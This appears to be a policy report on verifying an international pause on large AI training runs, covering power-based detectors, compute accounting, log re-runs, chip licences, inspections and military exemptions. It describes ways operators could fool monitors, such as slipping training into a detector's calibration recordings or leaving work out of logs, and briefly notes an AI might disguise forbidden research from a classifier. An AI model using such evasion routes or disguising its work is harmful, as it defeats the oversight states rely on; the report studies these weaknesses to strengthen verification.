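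Kimpson (2026) has since done this in a trial on a single chip, described in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. A current probe clamped to the power supply of an Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, recorded 23.4 hours of work. A program learned the pattern of the declared work (serving a model and idling) and flagged anything different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a day of continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

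At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour, though a single alarm is too little evidence to establish a rate. A large training run would set off many probes together, so inspectors could ignore isolated alarms.

A bigger problem is that the program learns from recordings made on the operator's own chips. If the operator trains a model during the recording, the program may later classify training as normal. Kimpson found that adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold reduced detection of one kind of hidden training to zero. The program raised no extra alarms on declared work and still detected undisguised training, so a simple test would not have revealed the fault. Inspectors would therefore need to control what the chips run during the recordings.

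The trial used one chip and a model with only 168 million weights, and no operator adapted its methods to the detector. Kimpson also describes two other trials from 2026, which used labelled examples to teach programs to recognise training. Gargiulo and Kulp measured chip current and reached 97% accuracy, while Rahman and Tajdari used readings from the chips themselves and reached 98%. But detection fell to between 48% and 88% in Gargiulo and Kulp's trial, and to 43% in Rahman and Tajdari's, against a diluted form of light fine-tuning that the programs had not learned from. Gargiulo and Kulp raised detection back to at least 98% with a second test. The initial accuracy figures are therefore a poor guide to how a detector would perform against a state that had time to look for its weaknesses.

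Power readings can also help inspectors check that an operator has declared all of its work. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the US research organisation RAND, call this compute accounting. Inspectors measure how long the chips were active and compare that with the time the declared work should have taken:

chip time accounted for = declared FLOP / (s × u)

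Suppose an operator runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, declares 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP of inference and says the work used 30% of the chips' speed. Those figures account for every chip. But if its engineers can achieve 40%, the same work needs only 7,500 chips, and the other 2,500 could do 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP of training in the same period. Inspectors could assume the highest plausible share, but an honest operator with inefficient software would then seem to be hiding something. Baker and colleagues report that the share can vary from under 1% to about 90%, depending on the work and hardware, and suggest that inspectors could help inefficient operators improve.

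Power readings reveal little about a company beyond how busy it is. Limits on network connections also reveal little about the company, but they both show and restrict what its chips can do. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a very slow link to everything else. The slow link can carry the text of questions and answers but not the large updates that chips exchange during training. They think operators could set this up with minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not need to see any code.

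The margin may be smaller than it seems. Suppose the 128 chips produce 100,000 tokens per second at 4 bytes each. A link just fast enough for that text would take four days to send the weights of a 72-billion-weight model, which total about 144 gigabytes. But commercial services send each token in about 200 bytes of packaging, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026). A link sized for that traffic could send the weights every two hours, which may be often enough for low-communication training. The limit would therefore have to be close to what the text alone needs. Even without an outside link, 128 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven and a half months.

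Cankaya and colleagues propose recording everything that enters or leaves a data centre. A device on its outside connections would calculate a hash of the data, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, but they could later pick some at random and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. The device would also alter parts of the traffic that could carry hidden messages, such as its timing.

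The design is meant to stop an operator from secretly extracting the results of undeclared work, but it does not prevent the work itself. This helps against secret training, because a large model's weights are hard to hide in other traffic. It helps less against automated research, because a better training method may fit in a few pages of text. Nobody had built a demonstration device when the paper appeared in June 2026, though Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers could build one in a few months.

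Monitoring the links between chips would reveal more, but each monitoring point could keep only samples of the data. Baker and colleagues estimate that one point could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less. Nobody has yet worked out how to tell from samples whether the chips ran only the declared program.

### Re-running samples of declared work

Inspectors can check a declaration by repeating some of the work. During training, the operator saves copies of the model at regular intervals, along with the code and data. Inspectors choose two neighbouring copies, repeat the training from the earlier one and check whether the result matches the later one. For inference, they put a sample of past questions to the declared model and compare its answers with the original ones.

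Inspectors need to repeat only a small part of the logged work. If a share p of the logged segments is false and inspectors check k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 1% false and 300 checks, the chance is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, as in the spot checks of a chip register. It hardly depends on the total number of segments. At the site with 100,000 H100s, 1% of a month's work is about 10^24 FLOP, so 300 checks a month would probably expose a run of that size if the operator had logged it as something else.

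If inspectors draw one sample from a whole year's log, a run makes up a smaller share of the work and they need more checks:

| Falsely logged run | Share of the site's work in a year | Random checks for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.08% | about 3,800 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 0.8% | about 380 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8% | about 37 |

These checks cover only work that appears in the log. Suppose the operator logs 90% of its chip time honestly and leaves out the rest. Then p is zero, and inspectors will find nothing false even if they repeat every segment. The missing 10% is equivalent to 10,000 chips running full time, enough for a run of 10^24 FLOP in three days. Inspectors therefore need separate evidence that the log is complete, such as compute accounting, and any errors in that evidence will also affect their conclusions. An operator could also fill the gap in the log by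 declaring the same work twice, so inspectors would have to look for duplicates.

Rerunning honestly reported work may not reproduce the original result exactly, because chips round numbers, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. If inspectors tolerate small differences, a dishonest operator may be able to hide something within that tolerance. Baker and colleagues think operators could make inference exactly repeatable, for example by using whole-number arithmetic and recording every random choice. For training, they suggest tests to catch forged logs, such as making the operator use the data in a random order it did not choose. Researchers have tried these tests only in limited experiments, and new kinds of forgery may get past them.

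Re-running work requires material far more sensitive than a power reading, including weights, code and customers' messages. Storing this material costs roughly 0.01% as much as processing it, but companies and states will not want a rival to see it. The proposed solution is a small data centre that both sides trust. The inspecting side would supply and run the machines, while the inspected side would control what information left the building, perhaps only a pass or fail. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order".

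### Records and licences built into chips

Cryptography can stop an operator from rewriting its log later. If the operator gives inspectors a hash of each saved copy of the model during training, it can't later substitute another copy without the hash changing. This proves that the log is the one the operator originally made, but not that it was true or complete.

Checking what declared chips are used for would require the chips themselves to record everything they ran and sign the record with a secret key. Baker and colleagues would build this on secure boot, a feature that lets a chip start only with approved system software. Confidential computing could then let an approved program examine the records without showing them to the inspectors. Confidential computing already works on a limited scale on Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative,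 and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot safety evaluation with Anthropic.

That protection may be enough for ordinary customers, but a pause also has to withstand states, which may control the companies that design or make the chips. In 2024, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in confidential computing and related security technologies, counting both its own and AMD's. Manufacturers often can't fix such flaws in chips they have already sold. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. By the end of 2025, the world had the equivalent of about 20 million H100s.

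Chips could also limit their own use. H100s already count the operations they perform, but Ansari considers these counters weak protection because they are fault-finding tools that software can access. One proposal would place 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, using less than 1% of its area. Each block would hold an allowance that shrank as the chip worked, and the chip would need a new licence when the allowance ran out.

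Licences could instead expire after a set time. At full speed and 8-bit precision, 1,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about six days, so a licence would have to expire sooner to keep a cluster of that size below the limit. If the protection held, licences would work on hidden chips too, which no other check on chip use can do. But whoever issued the licences could shut down another country's data centres by withholding them. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to agree before anyone can refuse a licence, or letting each state license its own chips while inspectors watch.

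Scher and Thiergart hoped to fit add-on secure processors to existing chips within a few years, and these could also count operations. In 2026, though, Ansari still rated such counting as needing research and cited an assessment that no working prototypes existed. He also cited an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take four more years for enough chips to have the feature. If work had begun in April 2026, the controls would become widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Avellar expects some export checks on how customers use chips to be feasible within about a year, like the location checks.

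### Cameras, inspectors and staff

Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare rely on on-site inspectors. Only four use checks built into the chips, and four use cryptographic proof of training. Inspectors and cameras need no new technology, and they make the other methods more reliable. They can confirm that chips have not moved, that nobody has tampered with the sensors, and that no cable bypasses a meter or network tap. Baker and colleagues suggest copying the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which uses cameras that reveal tampering and inspects buildings during construction to rule out hidden rooms.

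Cameras can't show what a chip is calculating, but inspectors can ask for code and question staff, at the risk of learning trade secrets. Large projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI credited 287 people for GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 for Gemini. To protect anyone who wants to report a breach, Baker and colleagues propose that employees regularly visit an office run by the inspectors, all for the same length of time. But a secret project using 1% of a site's chips might involve very few people who could report it.

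Automated research requires the most intrusive checks, because inspectors have to find out what people asked a permitted model to do. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers using another program to classify this work automatically. But users, or the AI itself, might disguise forbidden research as something harmless, much as people now trick chatbots into answering questions they should refuse. A request to make a weather model train faster could be innocent or help someone train a language model. Scher and Thiergart suggest designing models to refuse work that breaks an agreement. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research, but may become extremely difficult with more capable ones.

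### How the methods fit together

Baker and colleagues combine these methods in a six-layer scheme: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each layer should be able to detect a violation by itself, so a state would have to defeat all six. They consulted 18 experts and found a plausible answer to every method of evasion they identified, but many of the technologies do not exist yet or lack serious testing.

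The scheme covers the use of thousands of chips for several months. At 40% utilization, 3,000 H100s would perform almost 10^25 FLOP in three months, about ten times the limit in the draft agreement from Scher and colleagues. Baker and colleagues think that chip features and network taps might also catch smaller violations. They doubt that the other layers would, because a small project needs few people and could go undetected within the sensors' margin of error. The six layers therefore provide much less redundancy when the limit is low.

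Baker and colleagues expect the three layers that depend on people to provide some assurance with little preparation, but warn that a state could probably get around the three technical layers until research advances substantially. Scher and Thiergart similarly find that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research. But physical access can often substitute for missing technology, so they think verification is likely feasible even at short notice if governments are willing. Ansari is more pessimistic about hardware, because the controls that a treaty needs most are the least developed. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that rules on data-centre computation are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort.

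The trials since then have made power measurement more credible, but verification still needs trusted clusters or secure chips. Five years is also a long time to wait, because better algorithms could use up a hundredfold safety margin in about two years.

### Switching the chips off

The draft agreement from Scher and colleagues requires operators to switch the chips off when other methods can't provide enough assurance. On-site inspectors or another approved method must then continually confirm that the chips are not running.

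Confirming that chips are switched off is the most certain check because nobody has to interpret what the chips are doing. A chip without power can't train a model, serve customers or do research. Inspectors can count the chips, disconnect and seal their power supplies, and put meters on the racks. A thousand H100s would draw about a megawatt if someone turned them on. Meters on the racks are better than one for the whole building, where lighting and other equipment could mask a few chips. Inspectors can do all of this with existing equipment and without seeing weights, code or customers' messages.

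Shutdown covers only declared chips, and it is easy to reverse. If a state expelled the inspectors and switched 100,000 H100s back on, the chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in seven hours. Moving the chips into sealed storage would delay a restart, but it would also make legitimate work harder to resume when the pause ended.

It is also the most expensive check, because it stops permitted work along with forbidden work. At $2 per chip-hour, the price Baker and colleagues use for the H100, a site with 100,000 H100s would forgo about $1.75 billion a year. At the same price, the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025 would forgo about $350 billion a year, not counting losses to businesses that depend on AI services.

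A partial shutdown would cost less, but it would help mainly if the compute limit were high. If operators switched off 90% of the chips at the 100,000-chip site, the remaining 10,000 could still complete a 10^24 FLOP run in three days.

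## Dealing with military and classified computing

A cloud company might let inspectors meter its racks, sample its work or switch off its chips. An army or intelligence agency would find this much harder to accept, because it uses the same kinds of chips for work that an enemy would like to see. But if a pause exempts that work, each state keeps hardware that nobody checks, and its rival has to guess how that hardware is being used.

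### What armed forces use frontier models for

Contracts show that the US armed forces want these models. In the summer of 2025, the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to develop prototypes for national security work. The agreements don't show whether or how the military has used the models in operations.

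The fullest account of actual use comes from a supplier, Anthropic. In February 2026 Amodei wrote that the department and other agencies used the company's model, Claude, for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations, and that the company had put it on classified networks. He had a commercial interest in saying so, but he was in a position to know. Evidence about particular operations is weaker. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people, reported that month that US forces had used Claude in the raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic would not comment on specific operations.

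Amodei was writing during a dispute between the Pentagon, which wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic, which refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A government that won't let its own supplier restrict how it uses a model is unlikely to show that work to a foreign inspector.

Commercial companies also own much of the hardware. Amazon and Microsoft run isolated data centres for secret and top-secret work. In November 2025 Amazon announced plans to spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing for US government customers. This would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity, enough for roughly a million H100s at about 1 kilowatt per chip. Part of that capacity is for unclassified work, but the plan shows how large government computing could become.

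The evidence on China's military AI consists mainly of tenders, patents and research papers. Reuters reviewed hundreds of these in October 2025 and found a dozen military tenders from that year that mentioned models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Researchers at a university in Xi'an claimed that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. Reuters could not establish how many of the products described in the documents existed. Some of the papers and patents mentioned Nvidia chips under US export controls, but it was unclear whether the institutions had bought the chips before the controls began. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so the Chinese armed forces can run its models on their own machines without the company's involvement.

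In both countries, the public record is mostly about armed forces running or adapting models that companies trained. A pause on training would allow much of this. But the same chips could also train a new model, and an inspector checking for such training might learn a good deal about the permitted work.

### What monitoring gives away

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse to give rivals enough access to verify compliance because that access would also expose other secrets. They use this to explain why rivals keep arming when they could often maintain the same balance of power with fewer weapons and save the money. They think the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete because a state can prove its compliance by granting enough access. Monitoring has to reveal enough to assure one side that the other is complying, without endangering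 the side being monitored.

They express this as a model of two states, one that might arm in secret and one that monitors it. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the first state keeps to an agreement if

[λ + d(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, and d is the chance that monitoring detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the monitoring state can offer for compliance, which the cheat loses when the cheating becomes known. G is how much more the cheat gains from succeeding than from being caught, and k is the cost of trying.

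As an invented example, suppose that S is 10, G is 60, k is 1 and λ is 10%. The right-hand side is then 5, so monitoring must detect at least 44% of unfinished efforts. If λ rises to 15%, it must detect at least 76%. Under a compute pause, λ would rise with the size of a state's unchecked reserve and with better algorithms. The pause would therefore need closer monitoring the longer it lasted.

There is also a limit to how much monitoring a state will accept. If monitoring reveals too much, the monitoring state may do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the agreement. An agreement is possible only if the required level of monitoring is below this limit. Coe and Vaynman find that if monitoring had no effect on security, the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat.

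Two of the model's assumptions are doubtful for AI. The first is that success becomes known immediately, because a newly armed state wants its rival to notice. A state that had trained a forbidden model might prefer to use it quietly, for example in cyber operations or further research. If only monitoring could reveal its success, the required detection rates in the example would rise from 44% to 50% and from 76% to 80%. The second is that monitoring raises no false alarms. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest number would not change their results but that many would make agreements harder to sustain, and detectors of hidden training still raise many false alarms.

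One of their historical cases is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. The office responsible for hiding the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to contain weapons work, so inspectors had reason to examine both. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons. Under a compute pause, a state may likewise keep inspectors out of a military data centre to protect secrets unrelated to training.

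Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because inspectors would see how weak those forces were. A minister spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and the government feared that France would stop believing its promise of help against Germany. An inspector counting working chips might likewise find that a state's military AI was much smaller than its rivals assumed.

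Even a list of sites could be dangerous. The draft agreement from Scher and colleagues would gather chips into fewer places, partly because these are easier to monitor and, if necessary, disable. A military planner could use a list of those places to choose targets. Data on how heavily the chips were used could also be sensitive, since a sudden rise might reveal preparations for an operation.

Political judgement partly determines how severe the trade-off is. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile facilities "anytime anywhere", then concluded that it could not accept such inspections of its own sites. Soviet leaders later came to think their generals resisted inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military power. In a later book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible. States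 that expect deception may then accept intensive verification as a calculated risk.

### Telling military work from civilian work

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask why states have managed to limit some technologies with civilian uses but not others. They examined 24 military technologies and found that two properties mattered. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, which determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how many other secrets an inspector might see.

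| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles: long-range missiles from the 1970s | Inspections risk exposing secrets, but states can limit them: warships, aircraft |
| **Military and civilian uses hard to tell apart** | Needs intrusive inspections, which states can often accept: nuclear fuel production | "Dead zone", where agreements almost always fail: drones, cyber weapons, modern satellites |

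Nuclear fuel is a useful comparison because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. States still let the IAEA into civilian plants, and Vaynman and Volpe think this is because nuclear technology is isolated from most other military activity. A visitor to an enrichment plant learns little about tanks or aircraft, whereas one to a military data centre might learn about intelligence, logistics and targeting.

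Satellites are more like AI. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and armed forces and companies were using satellites for more and more purposes. The superpowers tried and failed three times to ban anti-satellite weapons. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, and that the information inspections disclosed could create an unacceptable risk. The main exception in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, whose verification is so weak that it hardly counts as a success.

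Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too. They predict that inspectors will be unable to tell military systems from civilian ones without examining their inner workings, and that states will refuse such inspections. They suggest that states restrict behaviour instead of technology, as the American and Chinese leaders did when they affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. But other states can see a breach of such a rule only after it happens, which would be too late for a pause meant to prevent a dangerous model from existing.

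Their forecast is about controls on military applications of AI, whereas a compute pause limits the size of training runs. If nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, an inspector needs to know how large a run is, but not whether it is military or civilian. The inspector still has to tell training from inference, which is difficult, but does not have to find out what the inference is for. Integration remains a problem because the building contains other secrets. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, limiting the size of runs moves the problem some way out of the dead zone towards the top right of the table, where states have reached agreements by restricting what inspectors may see.

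An exemption for military work would undo this advantage, because inspectors would have to decide which runs were really military and could do so only by looking at the runs' content.

The study does not settle how a pause would fare. According to the study, no international agreement limits most of the technologies it excluded, which include components such as microprocessors. Its cases therefore include no close precedent for a pause.

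Technologies can also become easier to distinguish. In 1964, when Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as missiles, the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets had become larger and visibly different. The United States dropped its demand for inspections, and the two sides reached agreement. Coe and Vaynman credit improved satellite surveillance, while Vaynman and Volpe argue that the divergence of the rockets mattered independently. States could try both approaches with AI. They could improve surveillance, and they could deliberately make military computing easier to distinguish from the computing used for large training runs, for instance by giving armed forces small groups of chips whose slow outside links make them poorly suited to such runs.

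### Exempting military sites

Existing AI laws generally exclude defence. The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company operates them. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law excludes matters of national defence and doesn't require states to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. These exclusions suggest that governments would expect a similar exemption from a pause. Such an exemption would do more harm in a pause than in laws about product safety or human rights. A hospital's AI system still has to meet those laws even if an army's does not, but a single exempt training run could produce the model that a pause was meant to prevent.

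If each state could keep 100,000 H100-equivalents for defence without disclosing how it used them, each reserve would be only about 0.5% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. At 40% utilization, it would pass 10^24 FLOP in seven hours and 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. The million or so H100s that Amazon's planned capacity could power would reach 10^26 FLOP in only about three days.

The exemption would also attract non-military work. Because cloud companies run classified data centres, a government could move a commercial developer's project into one and call it defence research. It would not need a secret building, and every chip would still be accounted for in the register.

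The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a precedent for leaving out military sites. Coe and Vaynman explain that inspectors closely monitored reactors and centrifuge plants but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. They defend this as possibly the best deal available, since access to the bases could have given the United States targets for an attack. The deal could tolerate that gap because a bomb needs fissile material, and inspectors were monitoring the plants that produce it. The equivalent for a pause is to leave the military site closed but control what goes into it.

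### Capping the military's chips

If inspectors follow every new chip from the factory, they can know how many enter a military site without going in. A pause could therefore let each state keep a fixed number of chips for secret work. For the cap to be safe by itself, that number must be too small to complete a forbidden run in the time available. At 16-bit precision and 40% use, the largest safe numbers are:

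| Training limit | Chips that need a month to reach it | Chips that need a year to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | about 960 | about 80 |
| 10^25 FLOP | about 9,600 | about 800 |
| 10^26 FLOP | about 96,000 | about 8,000 |

The one-month column applies only if something reliably interrupts a run every month, such as inspectors confirming that the chips have been wiped. Without such interruptions, even the numbers in the one-year column are too high for a pause longer than a year. Switching to 8-bit precision would roughly halve all these numbers, and better algorithms would reduce them further each year.

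Eighty chips would support a fair amount of inference for an army. At a tenth of their full speed, they could run about 800 copies of a 100-billion-weight model at once, each generating 50 tokens a second. This might be enough for planning staff and analysts in normal times. It would not be enough to process all of a country's intercepted communications, and armed forces also want spare capacity for a war, so each government would probably ask for far more than 80 chips.

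A cap of several thousand chips looks much easier to negotiate under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, but its value depends on a complete inventory of the state's chips. If the state also has 10,000 chips from before the register began, it can hide them inside the closed site, where their heat and electricity use have a legitimate explanation. Confirming that the site contains no more chips than the cap allows therefore requires some form of access or outside measurement.

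A cap on large clusters would leave out most computers inside drones, vehicles and missiles, which are individually too small to train a frontier model. This is probably sensible, because covering the weapons themselves would make the pause harder to verify for little gain. Harack and colleagues rate rules on AI-enabled weapons as verifiable only to a very limited degree today, and to a limited degree after five years of serious work. They are much more hopeful about data centres.

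### Inspecting under managed access

Managed access means that inspectors enter a site under agreed restrictions that protect secrets unrelated to the rule they are checking. The main precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member request a challenge inspection of a suspected site in another member state, including a military base. The inspected state may cover equipment, remove papers, limit chemical tests to showing whether banned substances are present, and ask inspectors to choose a sample of buildings instead of visiting all of them. If it withholds access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion by other means.

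Covering equipment and inspecting only a sample of buildings would work well for counting chips. Inspectors could pick racks at random and check serial numbers with the screens turned off. But the convention also lets the inspected state log off its computers. This hardly hinders a chemical inspector, because the evidence is in tanks, pipes and waste, whereas an inspector looking for forbidden training needs to know what the computers were doing.

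The convention's inspection timing doesn't suit computing well either. A country gets at least 12 hours' notice, and inspectors can then wait up to 108 hours after arriving there before they get inside the site's perimeter. Chemicals may still leave traces after those five days, but in that time 100,000 H100s could do about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and the operator could copy the weights elsewhere and delete the files. Inspectors watch vehicles leaving the site while they wait, which would help against moving chips but not against sending a model over a cable. No state is known to have used the challenge procedure, so nobody knows how it would work in a real dispute over a military secret.

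The New START treaty between the United States and Russia is a precedent that both sides used in practice. It limited deployed nuclear warheads and allowed each country up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors received a list of the warheads on each missile, chose a missile, and counted the objects on its front end. The host could cover these objects, so inspectors learned how many there were but not their design. Each missile also had a unique identifier.

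Chips could have identifiers and covers too, but a record of computation does not stay informative between visits as a missile count does. Suppose a state has 50 military computing sites and inspectors visit ten, chosen at random, each year. If one site permanently holds too many chips, they have a 20% chance of visiting it within the year. If the violation is instead a 29-day run on permitted chips that leaves no trace, the chance that they visit the site during the run is about 1.6%. On-site counting can therefore enforce a cap on military chips much better than it can enforce a rule about how the armed forces use them.

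States are most likely to withdraw access for inspectors when relations are at their worst, which is also when their rivals are most worried. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* reports that the United States and Russia extended New START for five years in 2021. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes that Russia suspended its part in the transparency process a year after invading Ukraine. After withdrawing access, a state would need years to build a new missile force, but it could start a forbidden run on existing chips the same day.

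To check how classified computers are used without exposing the work, designers would have to limit what the inspector learns to a single answer. The United States devised such a check for the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of missiles that the Soviet Union could have made in the same factory as permitted ones. A sensor showed whether a missile leaving the factory was banned without revealing the design of the permitted missiles. Both sides could accept this more easily than visits to any site at any time.

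Harack and colleagues aim for something similar with AI. They deliberately assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to govern even that work in detail. In one of their schemes, states would install special-purpose verification devices in data centres and analyse the records in a jointly trusted data centre, like the one for re-running declared work. The inspector might then learn only that no run had exceeded the limit.

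The INF sensor looked for a physical difference that engineers knew in advance, whereas a program has to recognise training that its operator may have disguised. The device would also sit inside a classified network, and the inspected state would want proof that it could not leak anything. Coe and Vaynman note that a neutral inspection agency could in principle avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether a state complied, but the CIA's use of the inspections in Iraq gives states reason to doubt that an agency can keep spies out. Baker and colleagues value features built into the chips because they give the greatest transparency into what chips are doing, but that transparency also makes the spying problem worse.

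Staff interviews and whistleblowers would probably help less at these sites than at commercial ones. Baker and colleagues point out that whistleblower programmes depend on how many people know about a breach and how loyal they are, while interviews depend on whether those people can lie undetected. Those who run classified projects select staff for loyalty and tell each person as little as possible.

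### Checking from outside

States could keep inspectors out of the building but let them monitor its boundary. The INF Treaty again provides a model. Scher and colleagues describe how its inspectors could watch the gates of a former missile factory for up to 13 years, weighing and sometimes X-raying vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, but could not enter the site. Inspectors outside a military data centre could check deliveries for chips and meter the incoming electricity and network cables.

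A site's electricity use puts an upper bound on how much computation it could have done. With H100s at 40% use, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700 megawatt-hours, and a run of 10^26 takes about 70,000. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 7,200 megawatt-hours a month, so an inspector could conclude from the meter alone that it had not finished a run of 10^26 FLOP within six months. But the same site uses enough electricity for ten runs of 10^24 FLOP every month, so the meter could not show whether it had kept to a limit that low. More efficient chips would weaken the inference further, unless inspectors knew which chip models the site used.

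The meter could report a monthly total instead of a minute-by-minute record, to avoid exposing military activity. This would hide most short surges before an operation, but inspectors would also lose the patterns that can help distinguish training from other work. Inspectors would also need some assurance that no generators or buried cables at the site bypassed the meter, and a state could refuse to let anyone look.

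Without agreed boundary monitoring, a rival must rely on its own satellites and spies. Countries could verify the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 with their own intelligence because a battleship took years to build in an open shipyard. Satellites could probably find a military site with 100,000 H100s, but finding it would not show whether the chips were training a model or running one.

### Switching off or moving out

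Scher and colleagues don't exempt military computing. Their draft allows more automated checks at sites sensitive for national security, with less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security when they visit. But it also requires chips that inspectors can't adequately check to be switched off, with no exception for sensitive sites. Read strictly, this rule would require armed forces to either allow effective checks or switch off their chips.

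A general shutdown would reveal the least, but it would take away tools that armed forces already use, and each state would fear that the other had kept some chips running. Remote deactivation, which the draft lists as a possible method, would be even harder to accept because it would let the agreement's governing council disable chips when it could not verify compliance. Few generals would rely on hardware that a council including their main rival could switch off during a crisis.

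Shutdown is more realistic for chips that a military wants to keep but doesn't need every day. Inspectors could count and seal a wartime reserve of these chips without learning anything about current operations. If a state broke the seals, the other side would know at once, though it might have only hours to respond.

Moving computing away from other secrets would make almost every option easier. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. The 1991 START treaty similarly barred states from basing intercontinental missiles at space-launch facilities, which made it easier to tell the two apart. A state could keep a small, capped set of chips on its bases and put its larger military clusters in separate buildings. Inspectors could then walk past the racks without seeing aircraft, weapons or a command centre, though the computing work itself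 would still be secret.

With a limit of 10^26 FLOP, a separate military site could hold up to about 8,000 H100s, and inspectors could rely mainly on chip counts and a monthly electricity reading. If the limit were 10^24, any cluster of more than about 80 H100s could finish a forbidden run within a year, so armed forces would have to keep such a cluster switched off or let inspectors check how it is used. A low limit would therefore be hardest to verify at the sites that states most want to keep secret.

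## Getting states to acknowledge a pause

All these checks compare what a state does with what it has promised. A state acknowledges a pause when it says, publicly or formally, that it is bound by one. A state can also hold back without saying so, which is tacit restraint. Its rivals may benefit for a while, but they have no agreed limit to check the state against and may not notice when the restraint ends.

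### What a state may leave unsaid

A state may decline to say that a pause binds it or its armed forces. It may also refuse to accept that the other side has paused, or to admit that it has a programme that could be paused. Any of these refusals can undo a pause even if no state breaks the rules.

If no Chinese developer trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP for six months, the government may have ordered this, or the developers may be short of chips or busy with post-training. Unless the government says it is bound, American officials can't tell which, and a large run in the seventh month would break no promise. Chinese officials have the same difficulty when an American company postpones a run for its own reasons.

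A government that says it is bound by a pause may mean only that its companies are. If its statement refers to "developers" or "industry", the army can train a large model in its own data centre without contradicting the statement. A rival that thought the statement covered everyone will feel deceived when it finds out.

Most governments would pause only if the other side did too, so each has to accept that the other has stopped. Suppose the United States and China both stop training, but American officials don't believe the Chinese announcement. They may decide the condition hasn't been met and resume. Chinese officials, who kept their side, would see this as the first violation. Both governments could honestly say they had followed the terms as they understood them.

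The hardest step for a state can be admitting that a programme exists. South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. It had broken no treaty by owning them, but it didn't disclose them until March 1993. In the meantime, IAEA inspectors had to check its account of its enriched uranium without being told what much of it had been for. Similarly, a state that stopped a secret AI training programme without revealing it couldn't list it in a declaration or get credit for stopping it.

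### The Shenzhen understanding

Governments that reach an understanding may put little of it on record. For example, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions made with AI. The US government broadcaster VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included this. The understanding isn't a pause, because it doesn't limit compute, but it concerns military AI, where states are likely to find a pause hardest to acknowledge.

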